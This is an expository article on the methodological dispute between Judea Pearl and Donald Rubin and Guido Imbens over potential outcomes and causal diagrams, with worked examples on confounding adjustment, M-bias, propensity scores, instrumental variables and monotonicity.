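# Judea Pearl's dispute with Donald Rubin and Guido Imbens over potential outcomes and causal diagrams

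## Two ways of writing down cause and effect

Researchers use two main notations for cause and effect. With potential outcomes, they write down the outcome each person would have under each treatment, and treat the outcomes that didn't occur as missing data. With causal diagrams, they draw a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which nodes are variables, arrows are direct effects, and no path of arrows returns to its start. Since 1995, statisticians, computer scientists and economists have argued over whether researchers need the diagram or can manage with potential outcomes alone.

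Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, turned causal diagrams into a method for working out which causal questions a set of data can answer. He argues that researchers need diagrams both to state and to check their assumptions properly. Donald Rubin, a statistician, extended potential outcomes from randomised experiments to studies without randomisation, and he rejected diagrams as unhelpful. Guido Imbens, a Stanford economist and a co-author of Rubin's, used potential outcomes to show what economists can learn from natural experiments. In his review of the dispute, *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (Imbens, 2020), he describes the two frameworks as complementary but considers diagrams useful mainly for exposition and seldom necessary in economics.

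### Potential outcomes

The first notation starts with a unit, such as a patient, a pupil or a plot of land, and a treatment that the unit could receive or not. Y(1) is the outcome the unit would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome it would have without it. The effect of the treatment on the unit is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If a patient takes a drug, researchers can observe her Y(1) but never her Y(0).

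Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea of potential outcomes in 1923 for field trials of crop varieties. In the English translation, *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, Dabrowska and Speed, 1990), every plot has a potential yield for every variety, but the experimenter sees only the yield of the variety sown there. Neyman's formula for the variance of the difference between two varieties' average yields includes the correlation between their potential yields on the same plot. No trial can estimate this correlation directly, because only one of the two yields is ever seen on a given plot. He advised setting it to 1 and accepting that the standard deviation might come out too large.

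Rubin extended the notation to observational studies in 1974. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland considered a fourth-grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. Her school can record her test score after only one of them. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two ways around it. A laboratory scientist may assume that a piece of equipment behaves today as it did yesterday, and so compare the two days. A statistician can instead estimate the average effect over a population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. Because this equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], some units can provide information about the first average and other units about the second. Both approaches rest on assumptions that are usually untestable.

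The analysis now depends on the assignment mechanism, the process that determines which units get the treatment. In a completely randomised experiment, the researcher knows this process and it is unrelated to Y(0) and Y(1), so comparing average outcomes is enough. Outside experiments, researchers often assume ignorability, also called unconfoundedness, which means that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes among units with the same covariates. Treatment may still depend on the covariates in any way. In Imbens's ordering, the hardest case is when selection depends partly on things the researcher cannot observe. Econometricians have focused mostly on this case because they start from people who choose their treatments deliberately.

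Further conditions connect the notation to data. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2026), a side-by-side account of the frameworks, lists consistency, which means that the outcome a researcher records for a treated unit is that unit's Y(1). Consistency fails when one label covers several different treatments. One unit's treatment must also not affect other units' outcomes. Vaccines violate this condition because a neighbour's vaccination changes one's own risk. Finally, units of every kind must have some chance of receiving either treatment.

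### Structural models and the diagrams drawn from them

Pearl starts from mechanisms. A structural causal model is a set of functions that fix each variable from its direct causes and from unobserved factors. For the severity of an illness S, a treatment X and recovery Y, the model might be:

S = f₁(U₁)

X = f₂(S, U₂)

Y = f₃(S, X, U₃)

The U terms stand for whatever the modeller leaves unexplained, such as a doctor's habits or a patient's constitution. The functions can have any form, and the modeller need not know it. The diagram shows only which variables enter which function, here S → X, S → Y and X → Y. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that the assumptions lie in the links a modeller leaves out. Leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no effect, whereas drawing one only allows for an effect, whose size must be estimated from data. A modeller who suspects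 that U₂ and U₃ are correlated, perhaps because some unrecorded trait affects both treatment and recovery, joins them with a dashed double-headed arrow, and omitting that arrow assumes that they are uncorrelated.

To represent an intervention, Pearl replaces the function for X with a constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. He writes this as do(x). On the diagram, the same operation erases every arrow that points into X. P(Y | X = 1) describes outcomes among patients who happened to get the treatment, and P(Y | do(X = 1)) describes what would happen if everybody got it. The problem of identification is to show that one can compute the second quantity from the distribution of the observed data under the stated assumptions. Pearl's formal test is that any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data distribution must give the same value for the causal quantity.

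The same operation yields potential outcomes. For a patient with given values of S and U₃, Y(1) is f₃(S, 1, U₃), the solution of the altered equations. Pearl therefore derives Y(1) from the model, whereas Rubin takes it as a starting point. This is why Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, objected that there is "no such thing as a 'DAG approach'". In his account, the approach is the structural model, the diagram is a qualitative summary of that model, and the model includes potential outcomes. Pearl would still keep the algebra of potential outcomes. His 2009 survey recommends stating assumptions in a diagram, translating them into that algebra and carrying out the derivation there.

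The objection is sound as a point about definitions, and a researcher who adopts Pearl's models can still use every potential outcome. But it doesn't settle whether a diagram is useful once the potential outcomes have been written down. Rubin and Imbens wrote in their 2015 textbook that they had not found graphs "to aid the drawing of causal inferences", a line that Pearl quotes against them.

Pearl uses causal diagrams to trace where associations come from. A path is any chain of links between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path between treatment and outcome begins with an arrow into the treatment, as in X ← S → Y, and can carry association that is not due to the treatment's effect. A collider is a variable on a path into which both neighbouring arrows point, as in A → C ← B. It stops association from passing along the path unless the analyst adjusts for it, because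 learning about a common effect makes its causes associated. Pearl illustrates this with a toss of two coins. The results are independent, but once a witness reports that at least one coin came up tails, a head on the first coin means a tail on the second.

Pearl's blocking rule puts these cases together. A set of variables blocks a path if at least one of two things is true:

- the path contains a non-collider that is in the set;
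- the path contains a collider that is outside the set and has no descendant in the set (a descendant being anything that arrows lead to from it).

If a set of variables blocks every path between two other variables, those two are independent given the set. The back-door criterion applies this rule to choosing covariates. A set is sufficient for adjustment if it contains no descendant of the treatment and blocks every back-door path from treatment to outcome.

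### One example in both notations

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severe cases. Its doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (0.5) | 100 | 40 (0.4) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (0.9) | 400 | 320 (0.8) |
| All | 500 | 290 (0.58) | 500 | 360 (0.72) |

The crude difference is 0.58 − 0.72 = −0.14, so the treatment looks harmful, but within each row of patients the treated do better by 0.10. The crude comparison is misleading because four in five of the treated are severe cases, compared with one in five of the untreated.

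A researcher who uses potential outcomes assumes ignorability given severity, and derives the average of Y(1) in three steps:

E[Y(1)] = Σₛ E[Y(1) | S = s] P(S = s)

= Σₛ E[Y(1) | X = 1, S = s] P(S = s)

= Σₛ E[Y | X = 1, S = s] P(S = s)

The first line averages over severity. Ignorability justifies the second, since among equally severe patients the treated have the same average Y(1) as everyone else. Consistency justifies the third, because a treated patient's observed outcome is Y(1). The last line contains only observable quantities, and it gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. The same steps for Y(0) give 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60, so the average effect is +0.10.

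The notation also explains the crude difference. Holland shows that, when the effect is constant, the crude difference equals the effect plus the treated group's average Y(0) minus the untreated group's. Here the effect averages 0.10 at both levels of severity, so the same formula holds. Without treatment, the treated group would have recovered at a rate of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48, while the untreated group recovered at 0.72. The gap is −0.24, so the crude difference is 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14.

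With the diagram, the researcher first writes the distribution of the data as P(s) P(x | s) P(y | x, s), one factor for each variable given its direct causes. Setting X by intervention removes the middle factor, because severity no longer influences who gets the treatment. Summing over severity leaves

P(y | do(x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) P(s)

which is the same formula. It gives P(recovery | do(X = 1)) = 0.70, against P(recovery | X = 1) = 0.58. The back-door criterion gets there without the algebra. The only back-door path is X ← S → Y; severity is a non-collider on it and is not a descendant of treatment, so adjusting for severity is enough.

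Neither side disputes this agreement, and Pearl points out that ignorability leads to his adjustment formula. The formula is older than both notations. Wang and colleagues trace it to 1844, and early epidemiologists knew it as direct standardisation.

### Judging whether the assumption holds

Neither derivation can show that severity was the right variable to adjust for, or the only one. Half of the 400 treated severe patients recovered. If half of the 400 would also have recovered without treatment, then the treatment had no average effect on them, but the hospital's table would be the same. Ignorability excludes that possibility by assuming that their untreated recovery rate would have been 0.4, like that of the 100 severe patients whom the doctors left untreated. The diagram excludes it by omitting a double-headed arrow between U₂ and U₃. Some diagrams can be tested against data because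 their missing arrows imply that certain variables are independent. This one has an arrow between every pair of its three variables, so it implies nothing that the data could contradict.

So somebody has to judge the assumption from knowledge of the case, and the two sides disagree about how to express that knowledge. Pearl argues that people store it as plain statements about what affects what, and that ignorability forces them to translate it into statements about the independence of hypothetical quantities, which "ordinary mortals" cannot assess. In *The Book of Why*, a 2018 book for general readers written with Dana Mackenzie, he says he has yet to meet anyone who can explain ignorability in the language of those who must rely on it.

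Imbens thinks this misses the point. In his view, adjustment for covariates is so common and well studied that naming the assumption is probably enough for researchers to understand it, and a diagram would be unnecessary.

Imbens has the stronger argument in the hospital case. Someone who suspects that doctors withhold treatment from frail patients, and that frailty also slows recovery, can see at once that ignorability fails unless the records include frailty. Drawing arrows from frailty to treatment and to recovery restates this suspicion and adds little.

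Pearl's stronger cases have more variables. One diagram in his 2009 survey contains, among others, these two back-door paths:

X ← W₁ ← Z₁ → Z₃ → Y

X ← W₁ ← Z₁ → Z₃ ← Z₂ → W₂ → Y

Adjusting for Z₃ blocks the upper path, where Z₃ is a non-collider, but opens the lower one, where it is a collider. Z₃ alone is therefore insufficient, but Z₃ together with any one of Z₁, Z₂, W₁ or W₂ is enough. A reader can check this in a minute with the blocking rule. Pearl doubts that even the most experienced user of potential outcomes could reach the answer by asking whether Y(x) is independent of X given Z₃, and it is hard to see how anyone could without reconstructing the arrows. Imbens concedes that researchers in the potential-outcome tradition typically take the choice of covariates as given and generally recommend including every proper pre-treatment variable.

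He counters that the method can answer a causal question only if the researcher can already say how the world works, and that in social science it is much easier to think of a reason for including an arrow than to defend leaving one out. A full structural model also requires more assumptions. As Wang and colleagues point out, ignorability is an assumption about the effect of one particular treatment on one particular outcome. A structural model with independent unobserved factors requires claims about every variable in the system, including how the covariates affect one another, but it also identifies the effects of intervening on any of those variables.

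## From the 1995 objections to the letters on covariate adjustment

In 1995, Pearl presented his diagrams to statisticians in the journal *Biometrika*, which printed other researchers' comments alongside his paper. Imbens and Rubin (1995), in *Discussion of 'Causal diagrams for empirical research'*, praised him for formalising the old habit of drawing path diagrams. They also warned that his methods "can easily lull the researcher into a false sense of confidence", and said they would stay sceptical until they saw convincing applications.

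Most of Imbens and Rubin's objections concerned knowledge that a diagram leaves out. Suppose a treatment helps the sick and does nothing for the healthy. A user of potential outcomes can write that down directly, but an arrow from treatment to outcome doesn't show it. They made the same complaint about monotonicity (here, the assumption that nobody would take a treatment only if assigned not to) and about experiments with clustered units or treatments that carry over from one period to the next. They also wanted to keep the assignment mechanism separate from the model of how outcomes arise, because investigators often have some control over assignment but none over how outcomes arise.

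Imbens and Rubin were most specific about Pearl's example of smoking, tar deposits in the lungs, and cancer. Pearl had written that one could learn the effect of smoking from observational data, the "only provision" being that smoking causes cancer solely through tar. Imbens and Rubin replied that smokers might be more likely to live in cities and breathe in tar from polluted air, so that part of the association between smoking and tar would not be causal. In his rejoinder Pearl apologised for the phrase but pointed out that his diagram did rule this out, because it had no dashed arc between smoking and tar. He thought that every unlinked pair of nodes prompts the modeller to ask whether a link is missing. Both sides had a point, since anyone who knows the convention can find the assumption in the diagram, but Pearl left it out of his own summary.

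Pearl compared the warning about false confidence to keeping calculus from physics students in case they forget its assumptions. He thought statisticians' repeated warnings against confidence had already done more harm than graphs ever could. In 2014, on his blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, he traced an "arrow-phobic culture" in economics to this comment.

In another of the 1995 comments, Stephen Fienberg, Clark Glymour and Peter Spirtes wrote that even experts struggle to judge which independence statements follow from a set of assumptions. They had heard many statistically trained people deny that two independent variables become dependent after conditioning on their sum plus noise. That noisy sum is a collider, and the next dispute, in letters that began in 2008, was about adjusting for a collider.

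### Rubin's case for balancing every covariate

In 2007 Rubin published an article in *Statistics in Medicine* on designing observational studies in parallel with randomised trials. *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis* (Rubin, 2008) set out the reasoning more fully. An experimenter assigns treatments with known probabilities, gets groups that on average have the same mix of every covariate, measured or not, and finishes the design before any outcome exists. Rubin wants researchers with observational data to imitate this by treating the data as the product of a complicated randomised experiment whose assignment rules have been lost, and reconstructing those rules without looking at final outcomes. Researchers who haven't seen the outcomes can't steer the design towards the answer they would like. At this stage, Rubin would reject data sets that lack a key covariate or in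 which the treated and untreated groups barely overlap.

Rubin's main tool is the propensity score, the probability of receiving treatment given the measured covariates. Paul Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983 that, among units with the same score, the treated and the untreated have the same distribution of those covariates. A researcher with fifty covariates can therefore compare units with similar scores instead of searching for units that match on all fifty. Estimating the score requires no outcome data, so the researcher can keep revising it until the covariates are balanced between the groups. Rubin applied the method to the US tobacco litigation in *Using Propensity Scores to Help Design Observational Studies* (2002).

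The method does not specify which covariates to include. According to Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017), in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, Rubin argued that an observational study should balance all pre-treatment covariates because randomisation does. They quote him as writing in 2009 that "typically, the more conditional an assumption, the more generally acceptable it is". Ignorability does sound more believable among patients of the same age, sex and severity than among patients who share only an age. In his textbook, Rosenbaum likewise saw "little or no reason to avoid adjustment" for any variable that describes subjects before treatment.

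### M-bias with two coins

In 2008 Ian Shrier wrote to *Statistics in Medicine* about a diagram in which this advice seems to fail:

X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y

X is the treatment, Y is the outcome, Z is a measured pre-treatment covariate, and U₁ and U₂ are unmeasured. The diagram looks like a letter M when U₁ and U₂ are drawn at the top, hence the name M-bias. Z is a collider on the only back-door path, so that path is already blocked, and adjusting for Z opens it.

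An example with two fair coins shows how much harm this can do. X copies the first coin, U₁, and Y copies the second, U₂, so X has no effect on Y. Z equals 1 with probability 0.9 if both coins are heads, 0.5 if one is, and 0.1 if neither is. Heads is written as 1, and 400 units divide on average as follows.

| | X = 1 | Of these, Y = 1 | X = 0 | Of these, Y = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
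| Z = 1 | 140 | 90 (9/14) | 60 | 50 (5/6) | −4/21 |
| Z = 0 | 60 | 10 (1/6) | 140 | 50 (5/14) | −4/21 |
| All | 200 | 100 (1/2) | 200 | 100 (1/2) | 0 |

The crude difference is 0, which is correct. The treated do worse by 4/21, or about 0.19, within each level of Z. Knowing Z creates a negative association, as the witness's report does between the results of Pearl's two coins.

Propensity scores don't help. The score is 140/200 = 0.7 when Z = 1 and 0.3 when Z = 0, so matching on it is the same as matching on Z. This balances Z perfectly but unbalances U₂, which was balanced before. Among units with Z = 1, the second coin came up heads for 9/14 of the treated and 5/6 of the untreated. Ignorability therefore holds until we condition on Z.

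The result doesn't depend on the particular probabilities. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that Z = 1 when the coins show i and j. The coins are independent among units with Z = 1 only if p₁₁p₀₀ = p₁₀p₀₁, and among units with Z = 0 only if (1 − p₁₁)(1 − p₀₀) = (1 − p₁₀)(1 − p₀₁). Both equations hold only if one of the coins has no influence on Z. In special cases, such as when Z depends only on whether the coins match, the errors at the two levels cancel in the average.

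### The letters

Shrier had written that it "remains unclear" whether Rubin's method would introduce selection bias in such a structure. Sjölander (2009), in *Propensity scores and M-structures*, noted that Rubin's reply clarified several points about propensity scores but did not discuss this question. Sjölander concluded that the method does induce a bias. Shrier wrote again, and Pearl also sent a letter.

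In *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, Pearl (2008) gave the same answer and added that the propensity score is a probabilistic concept, not a causal one. In a very large sample, adjusting for the score gives the same result as adjusting for the covariates, with the same bias. He also argued that reproducing a randomised trial's result with propensity scores in one study doesn't justify using them in others, because unmeasured confounders may behave differently there.

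In *Understanding Propensity Scores*, a section of his book *Causality*, Pearl grants that Rosenbaum and Rubin stated the condition of ignorability clearly. He did not accuse them of a mathematical error. He argues that because readers couldn't judge whether the condition held, many came to assume that adding covariates would secure it. He reports that by then some federal agencies expected evaluators to use propensity scores as a substitute for experiments.

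Rubin's second reply appeared in 2009. Pearl (2009), in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, a report he circulated that May, quotes both replies in order to attack them. By Pearl's account, Rubin had first called himself "puzzled" and "confused" by the example and its terminology. Now he dismissed all three letters as resting on an "unprincipled and confused theoretical perspective". In the passages that Pearl quotes or paraphrases, Rubin defends adjustment in several ways:

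- M-bias is nothing new, because statisticians already know that two independent variables can become dependent given a third.
- Nobody would leave a covariate such as gender unbalanced.
- An exact M-structure is as unlikely as "trying to balance a multidimensional cone on its tip".
- The Bayesian paradigm tells researchers to condition on everything they have observed, and leaving out covariates is "nonscientific ad hockery".

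The remark about gender does not answer Shrier's question, because in most studies nothing else in the diagram causes gender, so it can't be a collider. The two men were partly talking about different things when they discussed rarity. Pearl is right that adjusting for Z creates an association between U₁ and U₂ without any fine tuning. But the crude estimate is free of bias only if U₁ and U₂ are exactly independent, and Pearl concedes that such pure cases may be rare. In response to the Bayesian point, he said that prior knowledge includes knowledge of causes, which is sometimes a reason not to adjust. The standard example is a variable on the causal path from treatment to outcome, which statisticians had long advised against adjusting for.

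In a passage quoted by The Incidental Economist's *Methods (kinda)*, Rubin still objects to diagrams, citing his 2009 reply for an example of the "bad practical advice" they can encourage. Pearl later wrote that Rubin had rejected graphs themselves as "ad hockery", but in the 2009 quotation the phrase refers to leaving out covariates.

### Seat belts in the tobacco study

Pearl took a real example from Rubin's own work: seat-belt use, the first covariate in Rubin's table for the tobacco litigation. Wearing a seat belt reflects a person's attitudes to social norms and to health and safety, but causes neither smoking nor lung disease. If attitudes to norms affect smoking, attitudes to health affect lung disease, and the two attitudes are independent, seat-belt use is the Z of an M-structure. Pearl put insurance type, club membership and home ownership in the same category, and argued that adjusting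 for seat-belt use was likely to add bias even if the two attitudes were not quite independent.

This example is weaker than the coin example, because people who respect social norms probably also tend to look after their health. If so, smokers and non-smokers already differ in their attitudes to health, and the crude comparison is biased too. A reader of the later blog discussion made a similar point, that leaving seat belts out doesn't remove the confounding by other risky behaviour. Andrew Gelman, who hosted that discussion, added that in litigation a judge sometimes decides which variables an analyst can use.

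### The exchange with Andrew Gelman

Gelman, a statistician and former student of Rubin's, took up Pearl's report on his blog in July 2009. In *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference*, he admitted that he didn't understand phrases like "collider of an M-structure". His best guess was that Pearl had in mind several errors that happen to cancel, so that fixing one makes the total worse. In the coin example, though, the crude comparison contains no error. Gelman was more persuasive in arguing that "Nothing is zero" in social science. If two traits might be related, he assumes that they are, at least weakly, and he has little use for methods that try to decide whether a link exists.

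Pearl had argued that the overall effect may be identifiable even when the effect within each level of Z is not. Gelman answered that the uncertainties at the separate levels should then cancel when averaged, and that if they didn't, the analyst must be missing some prior information. With the coins, the simple estimates don't cancel, since both levels give −4/21. The missing information is that the coins are independent and jointly cause Z, as the diagram shows.

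Gelman suggested in *Rubinism*, five days after his first post, that the two sides meant different things by "conditioning". A Bayesian conditions on Z by using its observed values to update a model of all the variables, which need not involve comparing treated and untreated units at each level of Z. Rubin, working with Joshua Angrist and Imbens, had put instruments into a model without using them as predictors in a regression. An instrument is a variable that affects the treatment, can affect the outcome only through the treatment, and is independent of unmeasured confounders. A Bayesian who models the coins correctly can therefore use every value of Z and still find no effect. This answers the objection to the Bayesian principle but not the objection to the advice about propensity scores, because matching on a score that includes Z does compare units at each level of Z.

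In *Resolution is Fast Approaching*, Pearl (2009) announced that Gelman had settled the dispute and listed what he took to be the agreed points. Researchers should screen variables before putting them in a propensity score, because some can increase bias. Whether they identify those variables from a graph or from Rubin's probability model of treatment assignment is a matter of taste. A full Bayesian analysis with a correct model and suitable priors need not exclude them in advance, though Pearl considered the place of M-bias in such an analysis still open. He ended by asking Gelman to sign the list.

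Gelman had conceded less than this. He agreed that the two were close, and that Rubin would keep instruments and intermediate outcomes out of the propensity score. He did not say the same of a pre-treatment collider such as Z, the case Shrier had asked about, and he could not agree to anything on Rubin's behalf.

### When adjustment still reduces bias

Later work has not changed the mathematics of M-bias. In *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment*, Ding and Miratrix (2015) agree that adjustment creates bias in an exact M-structure. They ask what to do in practice when U₁ and U₂ may be correlated, which would also bias the unadjusted comparison.

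The coins can illustrate this if they no longer land independently. X still has no effect on Y, so every non-zero number below is bias.

| How often the coins agree | Crude difference | Difference within each level of Z |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | +0.40 | +0.13 |
| 30% | −0.40 | −0.49 |

When the coins agree 70% of the time, adjustment removes about two thirds of the bias. It helps only when they agree more than about 56% of the time. When they tend to disagree, it makes a bad estimate somewhat worse.

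Ding and Miratrix study linear models. Let a and b be the correlations of U₁ with the treatment and with Z, and let c and d be the correlations of U₂ with Z and with the outcome. In an exact M-structure, the treatment then has correlation ab with Z, and Z has correlation cd with the outcome. Regressing the outcome on the treatment and Z gives a bias of −abcd/(1 − a²b²). If all four correlations are 0.2, the bias is only −0.0016, and if all are 0.5, it is −0.067. Large biases require a nearly deterministic system, like the coin example, in which X is an exact copy of U₁ and Y is an exact copy of U₂.

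Ding and Miratrix then let U₁ and U₂ have a correlation ρ. When all five correlations have magnitude 0.2 and the worst combination of signs, they find that adjustment increases the bias by about 17%, and that the increase stays near 20% as the correlations grow. This combination requires the product bcρ to be negative, as when two positively associated traits affect Z in opposite directions. Pearl had objected that nature has no preference for positive correlations. Ding and Miratrix agree, but reply that this three-way pattern is more specific than a negative correlation, and they found no instance of it among the published examples of M-bias they surveyed. They argue that in the seat-belt case the two attitudes go together and both encourage people to wear a belt. Unless the attitudes are very weakly associated, Rubin probably did better by including seat belts than by leaving them out.

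Ding and Miratrix conclude that, under uncertainty, adjustment is more likely to help than to hurt, though they recommend checking for near-deterministic relationships and the unfavourable signs. Their conclusion supports Rubin's practice more than his reasoning. They reached it by drawing the M-structure and asking how its unmeasured causes are related, and researchers who follow their advice have to do the same.

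### Instruments as covariates

The case against adjusting for everything is stronger for instruments. In this setting, treatment varies because of the instrument, an unmeasured confounder and chance. Comparing only units with the same value of the instrument removes harmless variation, so the confounder accounts for a larger share of what remains. Ding and colleagues call the instrument a bias amplifier. Earlier proofs covered only linear models, but Ding and colleagues prove that adjusting for the instrument can't reduce the bias, and may increase it, under much more general conditions. In the simplest version, the instrument and the confounder are binary, both make treatment more likely with no additive interaction, and the confounder raises the outcome.

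These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In one of their numerical examples, which does include an interaction, adjustment increases the bias from 0.0024 to 0.0034. The true effect is 0.0550, the crude estimate 0.0574 and the adjusted estimate 0.0584. In another example, adjustment moves the estimate slightly closer to the true effect of 0.0150, from 0.0173 to 0.0172.

Instruments are easy to include by mistake because they predict treatment well, and Pearl complained in 2009 that users of propensity scores were seeking out good predictors of treatment. Data on covariates and treatment alone can't distinguish an instrument from a confounder, so the researcher has to judge whether the variable is connected with the outcome other than through the treatment. Including an instrument by mistake only enlarges a bias that some other confounder has already caused, whereas leaving out a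 real confounder leaves all of its bias in place.

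## Instruments, monotonicity and what each framework can express

An instrument is a bad covariate, but economists often use one to estimate an effect when they haven't measured the confounders. Instruments are also Imbens's main example of a problem he considers easier to handle with potential outcomes than with diagrams. He circulated a first version of his review in May 2019, revised it in March 2020 and published it in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in December 2020. Pearl replied to the July 2019 version on his blog on 29 January 2020.

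Imbens offers five possible reasons why economists prefer potential outcomes, all of which Pearl disputed: assumptions such as monotonicity are easy to write down; the notation suits traditional economic models such as supply and demand, and ties causes to things that policymakers can change; popular research designs involve few variables; the notation works well for effects that differ between people; and Rubin's tradition offers practical guidance on study design, estimation and inference.

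### A lottery for tutoring

Suppose a school district holds a lottery for free tutoring. Z is 1 for pupils who win an offer and 0 for the rest, X records whether a pupil gets tutoring, and Y is a later test score. Some winners turn the offer down, and some losers' parents pay for the same tutoring. Comparing tutored with untutored pupils could mislead because tutored pupils may come from more ambitious families.

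Each pupil has a tutoring status with an offer, X(1), and without one, X(0). This gives four types:

| Type | Without an offer | With an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | untutored | tutored |
| Always-taker | tutored | tutored |
| Never-taker | untutored | untutored |
| Defier | tutored | untutored |

The data don't reveal every pupil's type, since a tutored winner could be a complier or an always-taker. In 1994 Imbens and Joshua Angrist nevertheless showed how to estimate the average effect among compliers, which they called the local average treatment effect (LATE). Besides an offer that changes some pupils' tutoring, they needed three assumptions:

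- Randomisation: the offer is independent of X(0), X(1) and the potential test scores.
- Exclusion: the offer affects scores only through tutoring. If Y(z, x) is the score with offer z and tutoring x, it does not depend on z, so one can write it as Y(x).
- Monotonicity: X(1) ≥ X(0) for every pupil, so there are no defiers.

Because the offer is random, the difference in average scores between winners and losers is the average change that an offer causes. By exclusion, an offer changes a pupil's score by [Y(1) − Y(0)] × [X(1) − X(0)]. The second bracket is 1 for compliers, −1 for defiers and 0 for everyone else. Averaging over pupils gives

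outcome difference = P(complier) × compliers' average effect − P(defier) × defiers' average effect

take-up difference = P(complier) − P(defier)

Without defiers, dividing the first line by the second leaves the compliers' average effect.

Suppose 70% of lottery winners and 20% of losers get tutoring, and winners score 2 points higher on average. Under monotonicity, the tutored losers show that 20% of pupils are always-takers, and the untutored winners show that 30% are never-takers. The other 50% are compliers, so LATE is 2/0.5 = 4 points. This may differ from the average effect over all pupils, because the lottery never changes whether the other half get tutoring.

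Suppose that some parents who would have paid for tutoring refuse it when the district offers it, perhaps because they resent the suggestion that their child needs help. Let 60% of pupils be compliers who gain 2 points from tutoring and 10% be defiers who gain 8, with 10% always-takers and 20% never-takers. Take-up is still 70% among winners and 20% among losers, so the defiers can't be detected from take-up rates. But the outcome difference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.4, and the ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which is smaller than the effect for compliers or defiers. If the defiers gained more than 12 points, the ratio would be negative even though tutoring helped everyone who got it.

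The diagram is the same in both cases, with arrows Z → X → Y and an unmeasured confounder U with arrows into X and Y. The missing arrow from Z to Y represents exclusion, and the missing link between Z and U represents randomisation. The arrow from Z to X shows that the offer may affect tutoring, but not whether any effect has the same direction for everyone.

Imbens considers this a serious gap because economic theory supplies many assumptions of this kind. If an instrument works as an incentive, people may ignore it but shouldn't do the opposite of what it encourages, just as buyers shouldn't want more of a good because its price has risen. He finds the diagram clearer than older econometric accounts, which stated the assumptions as correlations between instruments and residuals, but he thinks the choice between the diagram and the modern potential-outcome version is a matter of taste.

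Imbens also worries that it can be too easy to leave out an arrow. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie discuss a cholesterol drug trial in which some patients don't take their assigned treatment. They appeal to common sense to rule out a direct effect of the random assignment on cholesterol. Imbens replies that side effects might lead patients to stop taking the drug and seek another treatment. A missing arrow rules out a direct effect for everybody, but he recommends judging exclusion separately for always-takers and never-takers, as in Angrist's study of the Vietnam draft lottery and earnings, because it may be much more plausible for one group than for the other.

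### Pearl's reply on monotonicity

Pearl called it "logically impossible" for an assumption to be easy to state with potential outcomes and hard to state in his approach, because his approach includes potential outcomes. To make the point, he wrote the inequality for monotonicity once in each framework, and the two versions were identical.

This is a good answer if "his approach" means structural causal models. In the tutoring example, the model has a function X = f(Z, U), and monotonicity means that f(1, u) ≥ f(0, u) for every u. The answer fails for diagrams alone. Ibeling and Icard point out in *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) that no diagram with an arrow from Z to X implies monotonicity, because some structural models that fit the diagram contain defiers.

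| | Potential outcomes | Diagram with do(x) | Structural causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Y(z, x) = Y(x) | no arrow from Z to Y | Z is not an input to the function for Y |
| Monotonicity | X(1) ≥ X(0) | no way to state it | f(1, u) ≥ f(0, u) for every u |
| LATE | average of Y(1) − Y(0) where X(0) = 0 and X(1) = 1 | no way to state it | the same average, where f(0, u) = 0 and f(1, u) = 1 |

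A researcher also cannot derive LATE with the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for turning expressions that contain do(x) into ones that can be computed from data. According to Wang and colleagues, the rules are enough to derive every interventional distribution that a diagram alone identifies. They give no formula for the effect of X on Y in the instrument diagram. Pearl and Mackenzie accept this in *The Book of Why*, writing that instruments help uncover "causal information that goes beyond the do-calculus".

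Part of the difficulty is the notation. An expression with do(x) describes giving everyone the same treatment, whereas LATE depends on how each pupil would respond both with and without an offer. Wang and colleagues note that do(x) can't even express the average effect among people who took the treatment, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = 1].

Similar assumptions matter outside the study of instruments. In the hospital example, treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points at each level of severity. If treatment never prevents a recovery, exactly 10% of patients would recover with it but not without it. If it may cure some patients and harm others, that share could be anywhere from 10% to 35%, yet the diagram is the same in both cases.

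Pearl had a stronger case about effects that differ between people, because his structural functions had allowed each person to respond differently since 1995. He was also right that many instruments are valid only after adjustment for covariates, and that a graph helps researchers choose those covariates. The diagram still cannot express monotonicity, but a researcher can use its arrows to check exclusion and randomisation and then add monotonicity as a separate inequality.

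### Whether the frameworks are equivalent

In *Causality*, Pearl claimed of the two frameworks that "a theorem in one is a theorem in the other". Keith Markus challenged this in 2021. In *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, Weinberger (2022) explains that Markus distinguished two kinds of equivalence. Frameworks are weakly equivalent if one can interpret the formulas of each within the other, and strongly equivalent if they are different ways of saying the same thing. Markus argued that Pearl, by giving Rubin's notation his own interpretation, had shown at most weak equivalence.

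One of Markus's examples concerns correlated unobserved factors. A structural model without a double-headed arrow rules out the correlation, whereas the corresponding potential-outcome model may leave open whether it exists. Weinberger replies that the modeller can add the arrow. He thinks the test should be whether some model in each framework can describe a given situation, rather than whether models match one by one. He grants that the added arrow doesn't show whether the modeller believes there is a common cause or is unsure. He agrees with Markus that Pearl hadn't proved strong equivalence, but thinks Markus hasn't disproved it either.

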